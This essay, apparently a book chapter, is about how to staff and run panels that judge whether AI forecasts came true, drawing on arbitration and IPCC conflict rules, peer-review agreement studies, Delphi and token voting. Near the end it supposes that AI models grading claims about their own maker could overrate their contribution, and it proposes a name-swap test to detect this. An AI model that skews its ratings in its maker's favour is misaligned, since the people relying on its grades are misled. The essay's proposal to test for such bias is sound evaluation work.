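Suppose 200 people have the technical knowledge to judge whether an AI system completed a research project by itself. If 60% work for AI companies or own shares in one, excluding them leaves 80. If half of those depend on company funding, and half of the remainder have published forecasts on the subject, excluding both groups leaves 20. If a quarter of the 20 agree to serve, the panel has five members and no replacements.

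The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, acknowledges in its policy for study panels that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and that those positions may give them knowledge the panel needs. It concluded that it could not adopt rigid rules.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest alternative to exclusion. It lets readers decide how far to trust a member, but it may not improve the member's judgement. Under recusal, a member with a conflict withdraws from the case and does not vote. This works well if conflicts are rare, but if six of nine members have shares in the same company, the other three would have to decide cases about it alone.

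Balancing a panel helps when members have opposing opinions. Suppose two members lean low and estimate a probability of 6%, two lean high and estimate 25%, and a neutral member estimates 10%. The average is 14.4%, because the high estimates are further from 10% than the low ones, but the median is 10%. A balanced panel should therefore report the median. Balance is less useful for financial interests. Shareholders in two rival AI companies might disagree about whose system is better, but both could profit from a verdict that AI is advancing quickly.

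Experts can also advise the panel without voting. AAHRPP's *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* (2025), a set of standards for organisations that conduct research on people, bars ethics board members from helping to review a study in which they have a conflict of interest, except to provide information that the board requests. A panel judging AI forecasts could similarly put written questions to a company's engineers and publish the answers. The engineers would not attend the discussion, where they could steer members towards a verdict.

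### The arbitration guidelines

The International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024) require arbitrators, the private judges whom companies or governments appoint to settle a dispute, to disclose any fact that could make the parties doubt their independence. When unsure, they should disclose. Disclosure doesn't disqualify them, but they must step down if they doubt their own impartiality, or if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would think that something besides the merits of the case was likely to influence them.

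The guidelines sort common situations into four lists:

- **Non-waivable red:** the arbitrator cannot serve, even if everybody agrees. Examples include employees of a party and people with a significant financial interest in the outcome.
- **Waivable red:** the arbitrator can serve only if all the parties know about the conflict and expressly agree. An arbitrator who has already given one side an expert opinion on the dispute is on this list.
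- **Orange:** the arbitrator must disclose the situation, and a party that doesn't object within 30 days loses the right to do so. Many entries cover work for a party in the past three years.
- **Green:** the arbitrator doesn't need to disclose the situation. Belonging to the same professional association as another arbitrator is one example.

Shares can fall on any of these lists. A significant stake in a party is non-waivable red, and a smaller one is waivable red if the company is privately held. In a publicly traded company, a material holding is orange and an insignificant one is green. If an AI company went public, a panel member's few shares could move from waivable red to green, even though the member would have the same reason to want the company to succeed. A forecasting panel should set its limits by the value of the shares in a company, whether or not it is publicly traded.

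The guidelines also need adapting because a forecasting question can have thousands of parties. If 5,000 forecasters each have a 99.9% chance of agreeing to let a conflicted member serve, the chance that all of them agree is about 0.7% (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The charter should name one independent body to give or refuse consent on the forecasters' behalf.

### The climate panel's policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give somebody an unfair advantage (IPCC, 2024). It calls a strongly held view a bias, which is not a conflict if the person doesn't stand to gain from it personally. The IPCC deals with such views by choosing authors with different perspectives.

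Authors fill in a disclosure form before their appointment and report any changes every year. If they have a conflict, they can sell the investment or give up the position that causes it, or withdraw from the decisions it affects.

The two sets of rules lead to quite different results for some hypothetical panelists. The table assumes that the panel is judging a forecast about one AI company's system and that both the forecaster and the company count as parties.

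| Panelist | International Bar Association | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works for the company | Cannot serve | Has a conflict and must resolve it first |
| Ben owns a few shares in the company, which is private | Can serve if all parties agree | Must disclose them if significant, and could sell them |
| Chloe advised the company on another matter two years ago | Must disclose; parties have 30 days to object | Usually has no conflict, because the work is over |
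| David has argued online that this forecast was absurd | Must disclose; parties have 30 days to object | Has a bias, which other members should balance |
| Elena has written that AI progress in general will slow down | Need not disclose | Has a bias, which other members should balance |
| Farid is on the board of a group that campaigns for AI laws | Must disclose if parties might doubt his independence | Must disclose; may or may not have a conflict |

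The arbitration guidelines are better for past work. Chloe may hope that the company will hire her again, but the IPCC considers possible future jobs too speculative to count unless the person has already applied. The IPCC policy is better for general opinions, since almost everyone qualified to judge AI has some. David is a harder case because he has already announced his verdict. He could give evidence to the panel, but somebody else should vote in his place.

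The IPCC can make an exception for an author with an unresolved conflict of interest if the author offers a "unique contribution" and the conflict can be managed. It must publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. A panel might want a similar exception for an engineer whom a company paid to inspect its training records, if she is the only outside engineer who has done so. But she could share what she knows as a non-voting adviser, so the panel would rarely need to give such a person a vote.

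Someone also has to rule on the judges' conflicts of interest. The IPCC's conflicts committee consists of the IPCC's elected leaders and two people with legal expertise appointed by two UN agencies. Under the working rules of the IPCC (2012), two thirds of the committee must attend, including at least one of the outside appointees. Members can't rule on their own cases, but most of them may still have to rule on close colleagues. A panel that judges AI forecasts would do better to give outsiders a majority on its conflicts committee.

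The IPCC keeps disclosure forms confidential and destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle. This protects privacy, but if a forecasting panel did the same, a historian in 2056 couldn't check whether its founders had conflicts of interest. The panel could instead publish a short summary of each member's interests, such as "shares worth more than a year's salary", and keep the full forms in a sealed archive.

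### Hiding the forecaster's name

Judges without a financial interest may still be too generous to a famous forecaster. Huber and colleagues tested a similar effect in 2022 with an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and his much less famous former student Sabiou Inoua. According to *Pandora's Box*, they asked 3,300 researchers by email to review it. Of the researchers who saw only Smith's name, 38.5% agreed, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw only Inoua's. These percentages presumably leave out people who never replied, because only 821 of the 3,300 (25%) agreed.

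Smith's admirers may have been especially willing to review his work, which would make the groups of reviewers hard to compare. The researchers therefore randomly gave one of the three versions to each person who had agreed to review without seeing a name. The version with Smith's name got the highest marks. Since the text was the same and the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the name itself affected the reviews.

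Evidence from computer science conferences supports the same conclusion. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 conferences. Newcomers wrote a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for each conference's size, age and reputation. The conferences could still have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

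Organisers can easily anonymise an obscure forecast, but a well-known one is much harder to disguise. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes in detail how AI could advance to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of 2027. An editor could remove the names of its imaginary company, OpenBrain, and its AI system, Agent-1, but most people who follow AI would still recognise the plot.

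The organisers can test whether they have hidden a forecaster's identity by asking judges to pick the forecaster from a list of ten names. Judges who guess at random will be right 10% of the time. If 60% pick the right name, about 56% of them probably recognised the forecast, since 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1 ≈ 0.6.

For a probability verdict, members should already be writing down their own estimates before they see any forecasts. If staff then compare those estimates with the forecasts, members never need to see the forecasts, which is more reliable than removing names. A panel that doesn't see the forecasts can't judge the forecaster's reasoning, so a separate group should do that if it's needed.

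### When forecasters grade themselves

Forecasters who grade their own work are judging their own case, which the arbitration guidelines never allow. Some still do it, partly because nobody else may take the trouble. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, which they had helped write, with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives their results.

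Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each of 15 numerical predictions into a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category results, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%, or roughly 65%. Combining the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central to the pace of AI progress.

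This choice makes a large difference to the forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 84%, between spring 2027 and mid-2028. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering figure and published both. But they could have avoided having to choose by fixing the weights when they published the scenario.

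They also published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results. An outsider could check some of these much more easily than others:

| Subject | Prediction | Result as graded | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Yes |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 | Yes |
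| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Partly, from company statements |
| Size of the largest training run | Growth | Probably little growth since February 2025 | Hardly, because companies don't publish it |
| How much AI speeds up AI research software | A rise during 2025 | Behind schedule | No, because the result is the graders' own estimate |

The last row is the most troubling. Lifland and Kokotajlo now believe AI tools were less useful in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario, so their estimate for the end of 2025 is similar to their original estimate for the start of the year. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh, since there had been real progress during the year. A panel could grade the starting level and the rate of change separately, but it would need measurements from someone other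 than the forecasters.

The graders also had to decide which forecast to grade, because a graph published with the scenario contained an error. The graph showed how quickly AI would become able to complete longer programming tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the model behind it. A panel should grade the published curve, since readers relied on it, and use the corrected one only to judge the method.

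*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave predictions without numbers comments such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate". Readers soon found weaknesses. One objected to the claim that bioweapon capabilities were on track, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The AI Futures Project admitted to another reader that it had forgotten to comment on how soon companies release their internal models. A reader of a forum copy pointed out that claims about whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the intended goals, can't yet be graded the way test scores can.

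In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. It had also changed the list of predictions. It removed the computing predictions for late 2025 and the old benchmark predictions, including the clear miss on SWE-bench Verified, and split its estimate of AI's effect on research software into separate estimates for public and internal systems. A reader who sees only the two headline figures can't tell how much of the increase came from faster progress and how much from the new list. Grading both periods with the same list would show this.

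The largest miss in the August update was public awareness of AI, which had not risen in the survey the forecasters had chosen. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters are more likely to look for a better measure after a miss than after a success. An independent panel would score the forecast against the original survey and mention the survey's weakness in its reasons.

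Outsiders are not always stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, so about five months of predicted progress took six months, or 83% of the predicted pace. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays of the same name, was more cautious. It did not count AI revenue as a success despite favourable headlines, and it left the forecast of AGI by 2027 open because the deadline had not passed.

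Self-graders can at least publish their complete record. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. Because all the counts are published, readers can choose which rate to use.

Using AI to grade forecasts doesn't necessarily make the grading independent. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) delegated much of the scoring of ten personal forecasts to Fable and Sol, models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in how capable their models appear, so a panel that uses AI to help grade forecasts should include models from developers with no stake in the question.

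### Making members explain their reasoning

Conflict-of-interest rules don't ensure that members think carefully. In a 1999 review of experiments, Tetlock and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner concluded that people reason more self-critically when they must explain how they reached a judgement than when they must answer only for its result. For this to work, people should know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, because those who find out later tend to defend what they have already decided. They also shouldn't know what their audience thinks, because they tend to move towards that view if they do.

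Holding members accountable for their reasoning suits a panel that judges probabilities, because no later event will prove its verdict right or wrong. When the organisers appoint members, they should tell them that well-informed outsiders will read their reasoning. They should not choose those readers from only one side of the debate.

Unlike the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel should therefore publish the reasons it records for later members. It should also state in them what further evidence would have changed the verdict.

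Members who disagree should be able to publish a signed dissent, so that readers can see whether a 5–4 vote reflected a dispute about the facts or about the wording. With names published, readers can also compare members' votes with their interests. But a young researcher may fear that a dissent will offend a future employer. In such cases, the panel could give the names to the auditor immediately and publish them several years later.

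### Appeals and audits

An appeal should require a specific fault, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest, the use of evidence from after the cutoff date, a calculation error or a breach of the charter. If losing forecasters could appeal simply because they disagreed, almost every verdict would lead to a second hearing. People who did not sit on the original panel should hear the appeal. They should send the question to new panel members if the fault could have changed the result, but should not issue a verdict of their own.

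The 30-day limit in the arbitration guidelines is a reasonable model for an appeal deadline. The period should start when the fault could reasonably have been discovered, because a conflict of interest may stay hidden for years. Scores should also have a final date after which they no longer change. The panel should hear complaints about the same fault together. Otherwise, if 1% of 5,000 forecasters complained, it would have to hear 50 appeals.

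The guidelines also have a useful rule that an arbitrator's failure to disclose a fact doesn't prove a conflict. A challenger has to show that the fact itself gives good reason to doubt the arbitrator. Suppose a member of a nine-person panel hid a large shareholding and voted with a majority of five. Without that vote the result would be 4–4, so new members should decide the question. If the vote had been 8–1, the appeal body would need to know whether the shareholder had persuaded the others. The estimates members recorded before their discussion would help it find out.

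IPCC authors must obey a decision about their conflict of interest while it is under review. A panel could likewise let a verdict stand during an appeal, but it should hold back any prize money until the appeal is over.

An outside auditor can look for problems that no single appeal would reveal. The auditor should check a random sample of disclosure forms against public records and confirm that the published reasons match the evidence file. The auditor can also compare members' votes with their financial interests. Suppose members with shares in AI companies and members without them reached opposite majorities on 20 questions, and the shareholders favoured the companies on 16 of them. If each group were equally likely to be the one favouring the companies, the chance of the shareholders doing so on 16 or more questions would be only 0.6%. That result would be a good reason to have new members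 judge some of those questions again, though it would not prove that money influenced the votes, since shareholders may know more about AI.

### Secret or open deliberation

Panel members who discuss a case in private can admit confusion, try out arguments and change their minds without embarrassment. They also face less pressure from companies and campaigners. In private, though, a confident member could mislead the others with a false claim that no outsider would hear or correct. Public meetings would let outsiders correct such claims, but members might then repeat prepared positions and settle their real disagreements elsewhere.

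Delayed publication can provide some of the benefits of both privacy and openness. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee meets in private and publishes full transcripts about five years later. An AI panel could also meet in private, then publish its verdict with its reasons, the vote, and each judge's first and final estimates. It could release the transcript after five or ten years. If the verdict triggers a large payment, the auditor should be able to read the transcript immediately, because otherwise the money could be gone before anyone found a fault.

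## How far expert judges agree, and how to reduce the scatter

Two panels can read the same evidence file, follow the same charter and still reach different verdicts. To estimate how often this happens, organisers can give some cases to both panels and compare their verdicts. This works even when the verdicts are probabilities, because organisers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answer.

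### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two judges reach the same verdict. It can make judges look better than they are, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

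Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

The AI conference NeurIPS provides a good example. For the 2014 conference, its organisers chose about 10% of the submitted papers at random and had two separate committees review them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

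| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers (74.1%), accepting 22 and rejecting 101. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 26.5%. If their decisions had been unrelated, they would both have accepted 6.9% of the papers (0.259 × 0.265) and both rejected 54.5% (0.741 × 0.735), so chance agreement, C, is about 61.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) ÷ (1 − 0.613), or 0.33, which means the committees were only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

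When judges give probabilities or other numbers, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the judges' numbers that comes from differences between the cases. It was 0.70 for the readers who inferred probabilities from old intelligence documents.

### Two committees and 882 papers

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, again sending a random 10% of submissions to two committees, without telling reviewers that a second committee existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%, kappa 0.34). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Submissions had increased more than fivefold since 2014, but the researchers found no sign that decisions had become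 noisier.

The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The researchers counted these as agreements, although neither committee made a final decision on them. Excluding them raises the disagreement rate to 26.6% and lowers kappa to 0.31.

Percentage agreement is especially misleading when one answer is rare. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or special attention, and the other set chose 25. The two sets made the same decision on 95% of all papers, but they chose only three of the same papers, and kappa is 0.08. A panel on AI will have the same problem if it judges many milestones that few systems have reached, because members who answer No nearly every time will nearly always agree.

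A unanimous vote is also less reassuring than it seems. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

The organisers later showed the heads of these committees what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the heads said the paper was borderline. They stood by their own decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Panels could correct mistakes of this kind by exchanging reasons, but that would help less with borderline cases.

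### Bias and noise

Judges can agree and still be wrong. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision researcher Olivier Sibony define bias as the average error in a set of judgements and noise as the variability of the errors.

Suppose the evidence justified a probability of 10%, and five panel members estimate 10%, 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%. Their average is 18%, so their bias is 8 points. The average squared error is 96, which splits into two parts:

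96 = 8² + 32

Using the panel's average removes the 32 that comes from noise but leaves the 64 that comes from bias. If hindsight caused the bias, a second panel that also knew the outcome would probably say about 18% too, and their agreement would make both panels look accurate.

People tend to underestimate how much expert judgements of the same case vary. Sibony describes an investment firm that asked its analysts to value a company from the same financial information. Any two valuations differed by 44% on average. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that 828 senior executives typically expected expert judgements to vary by 10%, but that the true figure can be four to five times as large.

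Noise in a panel's verdicts can come from some judges being harsher than others, from judges reacting differently to the same case, and from a judge answering differently on another day. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split the variation in reviewers' scores into three parts: 1.28 for differences in quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for how generous each reviewer was, and 1.27 for individual opinions about particular papers. Correcting for generosity would remove only about a sixth of the noise (0.24 out of 1.51). A panel could estimate how much of the rest comes from day-to-day changes in members' judgment by slipping a few old cases into a later batch and checking whether members repeat their verdicts.

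Cortes and Lawrence warn against valuing consistency for its own sake. Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be poor. Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the submissions' citation counts seven years later. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers, but had some among the rejected ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but this suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

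### Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions

The closest precedent for a panel that judges AI forecasts in hindsight is probably a volunteer project that graded the predictions for 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine of the eighteen volunteers returned grades, 531 in total. One graded all 172 statements, and another graded only ten.

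Armstrong instructed the volunteers in writing to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. They also had to decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order so that people who stopped early would not all grade the same ones.

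About five other people graded the statements separately through Youtopia, a volunteering website. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares both groups' results with Kurzweil's own:

| Graders | Number of predictions | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia group | 171 | 30% |
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 | 86% |

One or two harsh graders could explain the gap between the two volunteer groups. The Youtopia group also worked without two of the other group's instructions, to grade each statement separately from its neighbours and to follow their random order.

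Kurzweil's much higher figures partly reflect how he counted. Armstrong's list split a forecast about roads into two predictions, that "intelligent roads are in use" for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, for a success rate of 50%. Someone who treated them as a single prediction could have marked it false, for a success rate of 0%. The panel should therefore divide a long forecast into separate claims before anyone grades it, and preferably ask the forecaster to approve the list.

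Different ways of counting are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and outsiders also disagree with each other. Luu's *futurist predictions* puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, though it may cover different predictions.

Armstrong later repeated the project for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. The standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged 0.97, where 0 is perfect agreement and 2 is the largest possible disagreement. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they rated false. They disagreed most about a claim that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue", whose truth depends on what "rarely" means.

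Judging from these figures, the intraclass correlation for a single grader was probably about 0.5. But each statement received about 29 grades, so another 29 people from the same online community would probably give it a similar average, though people from a different community might not.

### How many judges a panel needs

Organisers can also use the earlier formula for the reliability of k readers' average score, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), to help choose the size of a panel. If r is the correlation between any two judges' scores, the formula gives the expected correlation between the average scores of two panels of k judges.

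The 2014 NeurIPS results suggest a realistic value for r. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. Each paper had at least three reviewers per committee, and for three reviewers the formula gives 0.55 if r is about 0.29. Cortes and Lawrence's model implies a higher r of about 0.5 after correcting for reviewers' generosity, but the formula then gives a correlation of 0.75 between the committees' averages. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, so they agreed with each other more than with the other committee's reviewers.

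For yes-or-no verdicts, a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 84%

Adding judges makes a panel less accurate if most of them misunderstand the question. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

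Shared mistakes also limit what a larger panel can achieve. Suppose that in one case out of five, every member has read the same misleading report and gets the answer wrong. In the other cases, each member is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The table compares such a panel with one whose members make independent mistakes:

| Judges | Reliability of average score if r = 0.3 | Correct majority, independent mistakes | Correct majority, some shared mistakes |
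|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 90% | 80% |

In the last column, even a thousand judges couldn't do better than 80%.

Probability estimates have a similar limit. If each member's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are independent, the error of a nine-person average has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If any two members' errors correlate at 0.3, that standard deviation is 6.1 points, and adding more members can't reduce it below 5.5. Kahneman, in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), says that averaging the judgments of 12 insurance underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. But even if their errors were independent, 29% of the noise's standard deviation would remain. Any error caused by experience that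 all the underwriters shared would remain as part of the bias.

AI researchers mostly read the same papers and news, so most of them may believe a famous result that later turns out to depend on leaked test answers. A second panel of AI researchers would probably believe it too, which means that high agreement between panels cannot rule out this kind of error. Organisers should choose some members who follow different sources, such as statisticians who check test results or economists who study how businesses use AI.

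The evidence file can also cause shared mistakes, since a misleading or missing document can affect everyone on the panel. For a few important cases, the organisers could have two people compile files separately and give each file to a different panel. If the two panels' verdicts differ more than those of panels given the same file, the choice of documents probably matters.

### Voting before discussion

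The easiest improvement is to have members write down their verdicts before they talk. Sibony notes that if the boss gives an opinion first, colleagues tend to move towards it. In the earlier example, five independent members, each right 70% of the time, reached the right verdict 84% of the time. If the other four always copied the first speaker, the panel would be right only 70% of the time. Written first verdicts also let organisers measure the noise in every case without a separate experiment.

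Discussion may reduce the scatter less than people expect. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores for the same papers was 0.575 after the first reviews and 0.586 after author replies and discussion among reviewers. The discussions could still have corrected some errors that both committees shared, but they hardly made the committees more consistent with each other.

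The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces open discussion with anonymous rounds. Members first answer a questionnaire privately. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons behind them, and members can revise their estimates without losing face. After two or three rounds, the organiser takes the average or median of the final answers. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend using five to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge and weighting their answers equally. If suitable test questions exist, the organiser can instead weight members by their performance on them.

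Rowe and Wright's review favours Delphi. Delphi did better than simply averaging separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two. It also did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one. However, only five of the 12 favourable studies found a significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. Many experiments also used students or asked general-knowledge questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter.

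Several individual results matter for a panel on AI. One study found that Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would. In another, experts became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions. Rowe and Wright's own experiment found that accuracy improved most when members saw each other's reasons. Members who saw only averages or medians changed their estimates more, but the changes didn't tend to improve accuracy.

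A panel should therefore circulate members' reasons anonymously, not just the average answer. It should stop when the answers settle, even if members still disagree, since further rounds could push them towards a consensus that the evidence doesn't support. Face-to-face discussion between two private votes is a reasonable alternative. In six studies that compared this method with Delphi, discussion did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and there was no notable difference in three.

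### Splitting the question and duplicating the panel

Another way to reduce noise is to score parts of a question separately. Kahneman expects this to help because people tend to form an overall impression early and then look for facts that support it. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for different aspects of a paper. The direct evidence for separate scoring is weaker than the evidence for Delphi, and Rowe and Wright say the debate is unresolved over whether breaking up a complex probability estimate improves it.

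Splitting a question can also produce a contradictory verdict. Suppose an AI research project counts as a success only if it was long enough, free of human help and good enough to publish. Three judges might vote like this:

| | Long enough | No human help | Good enough | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
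| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Three judges can pass every condition by two votes to one and still all think the project failed, if each rejects a different condition. The panel's charter should specify whether the majority on each condition or the majority on the overall verdict counts. Voting on each condition makes the reasons clearer, but counting overall verdicts keeps the panel from announcing a success that none of the judges believes in.

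Sibony also recommends comparisons, because people usually agree more about which of two things is better than about what score each deserves. Members could compare a new case with cases the panel has decided. For example, the panel has already ruled out choosing between three drafts, so members could ask whether a researcher's help in the new case went further than that.

Duplicate panels don't reduce noise unless the organisers combine their verdicts, but they show whether the other methods are working. Duplicating 10% of cases adds about 10% to the work, as it did at NeurIPS. The sample has to be fairly large. If two panels agree 80% of the time, the standard error of that rate is 9 percentage points with 20 cases and 4 with 100. Estimates for the rarer answer are less precise because they rest on fewer cases.

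Organisers must also decide beforehand what happens if the panels disagree. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. That rule favours authors, but panels judging AI forecasts would declare milestones reached too readily if they used it. A third panel could settle yes-or-no disputes. For probabilities, organisers could average the two panels' estimates and publish the difference between them.

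### Language models as extra judges

Language models are attractive as extra judges because they can read long files and grade hundreds of cases at low cost. The evidence that they agree with people is encouraging but hard to interpret, because some agreement happens by chance. The model that graded web pages for El Lahib and colleagues matched human graders 76% of the time. If there were only two grades and everyone used the more common one 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.43. With four equally common grades, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa would be 0.68. Studies of model judges should therefore report the full table of grades, so that readers can calculate kappa.

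Bosse and colleagues' automated system resolved about 95% of its questions correctly, but these were short-range and had clear criteria. A model that can resolve such questions may still be poor at judging whether a research project was original.

Models can also make the same mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 90% of the time would produce a correct majority 97% of the time. Three copies of one model that always made the same mistakes would be right only 90% of the time. The agents that missed the official sanctions database in Bosse and colleagues' study, for instance, all ran the same Gemini model. Models from different companies may be more independent, but they were trained on much of the same text. Organisers should test how independent two models are by counting how often they make the same mistake on old cases.

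Sibony says that an algorithm removes noise because it always gives the same answer to the same case. Language models don't quite do this, because they usually choose words partly at random and developers often update them. Even a panel that has stored a fixed copy of a model should run each case several times, with the documents in a different order each time, and shouldn't rely on a verdict that changes with the order.

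A model may also be biased when it judges a claim about its own maker. Anthropic's estimate that its models led 26% of its AI research relied on ratings by those models. The models could have overrated their own contribution without anyone at Anthropic intending it. To test for this bias, organisers could give a model 100 files about AI achievements twice, once crediting its maker and once crediting a rival. Suppose the model changes its verdict on 18 files and favours its maker in 14 of them. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of 14 or more favouring its maker would be about 1.5%.

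Swapping names won't work if the model can identify the product from technical details. It also can't reveal a bias in favour of the whole industry, such as a tendency to conclude too readily that AGI has arrived. A panel should therefore leave the votes to people, and show them the model's reasons only after they have recorded their verdicts. Otherwise, a persuasive mistake by the model could mislead every member at once.

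## Settling disputed bets by token vote

A prediction market can settle a disputed bet by letting the owners of a cryptocurrency token vote, rather than by appointing judges. Each person's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they hold. Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, sends disputed bets to a token-voting system called UMA.

Polymarket's staff used to resolve disputes. According to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, the company began handing them to UMA in early 2022, when Polymarket settled with a US regulator. Leaving the decisions to UMA's scattered token holders supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US rules. Polymarket therefore had a legal reason to choose token voting, whether or not it thought the votes would be accurate.

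### How a bet reaches a vote

Polymarket describes these steps:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. Other people have two hours to dispute it by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, each winning share pays $1, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a dispute, somebody makes a second proposal. Only a dispute over this one leads to a vote.
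4. For 24 to 48 hours, people post evidence and arguments on Discord, an online chat service.
5. Token holders vote over about 48 hours.

To vote, holders must first stake (lock up) their tokens. According to UMA's instructions to voters, they then submit sealed votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. The Polymarket Guide, a community handbook, says the winning answer needs at least 5 million tokens and more than 65% of the vote. A disputed bet usually takes four to six days to resolve.

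The bond alone is a weak safeguard. Suppose a trader will gain $50,000 if a false answer stands and lose $750 if somebody objects to it. Proposing that answer is worthwhile if the chance that nobody will object within two hours is above 1.5%.

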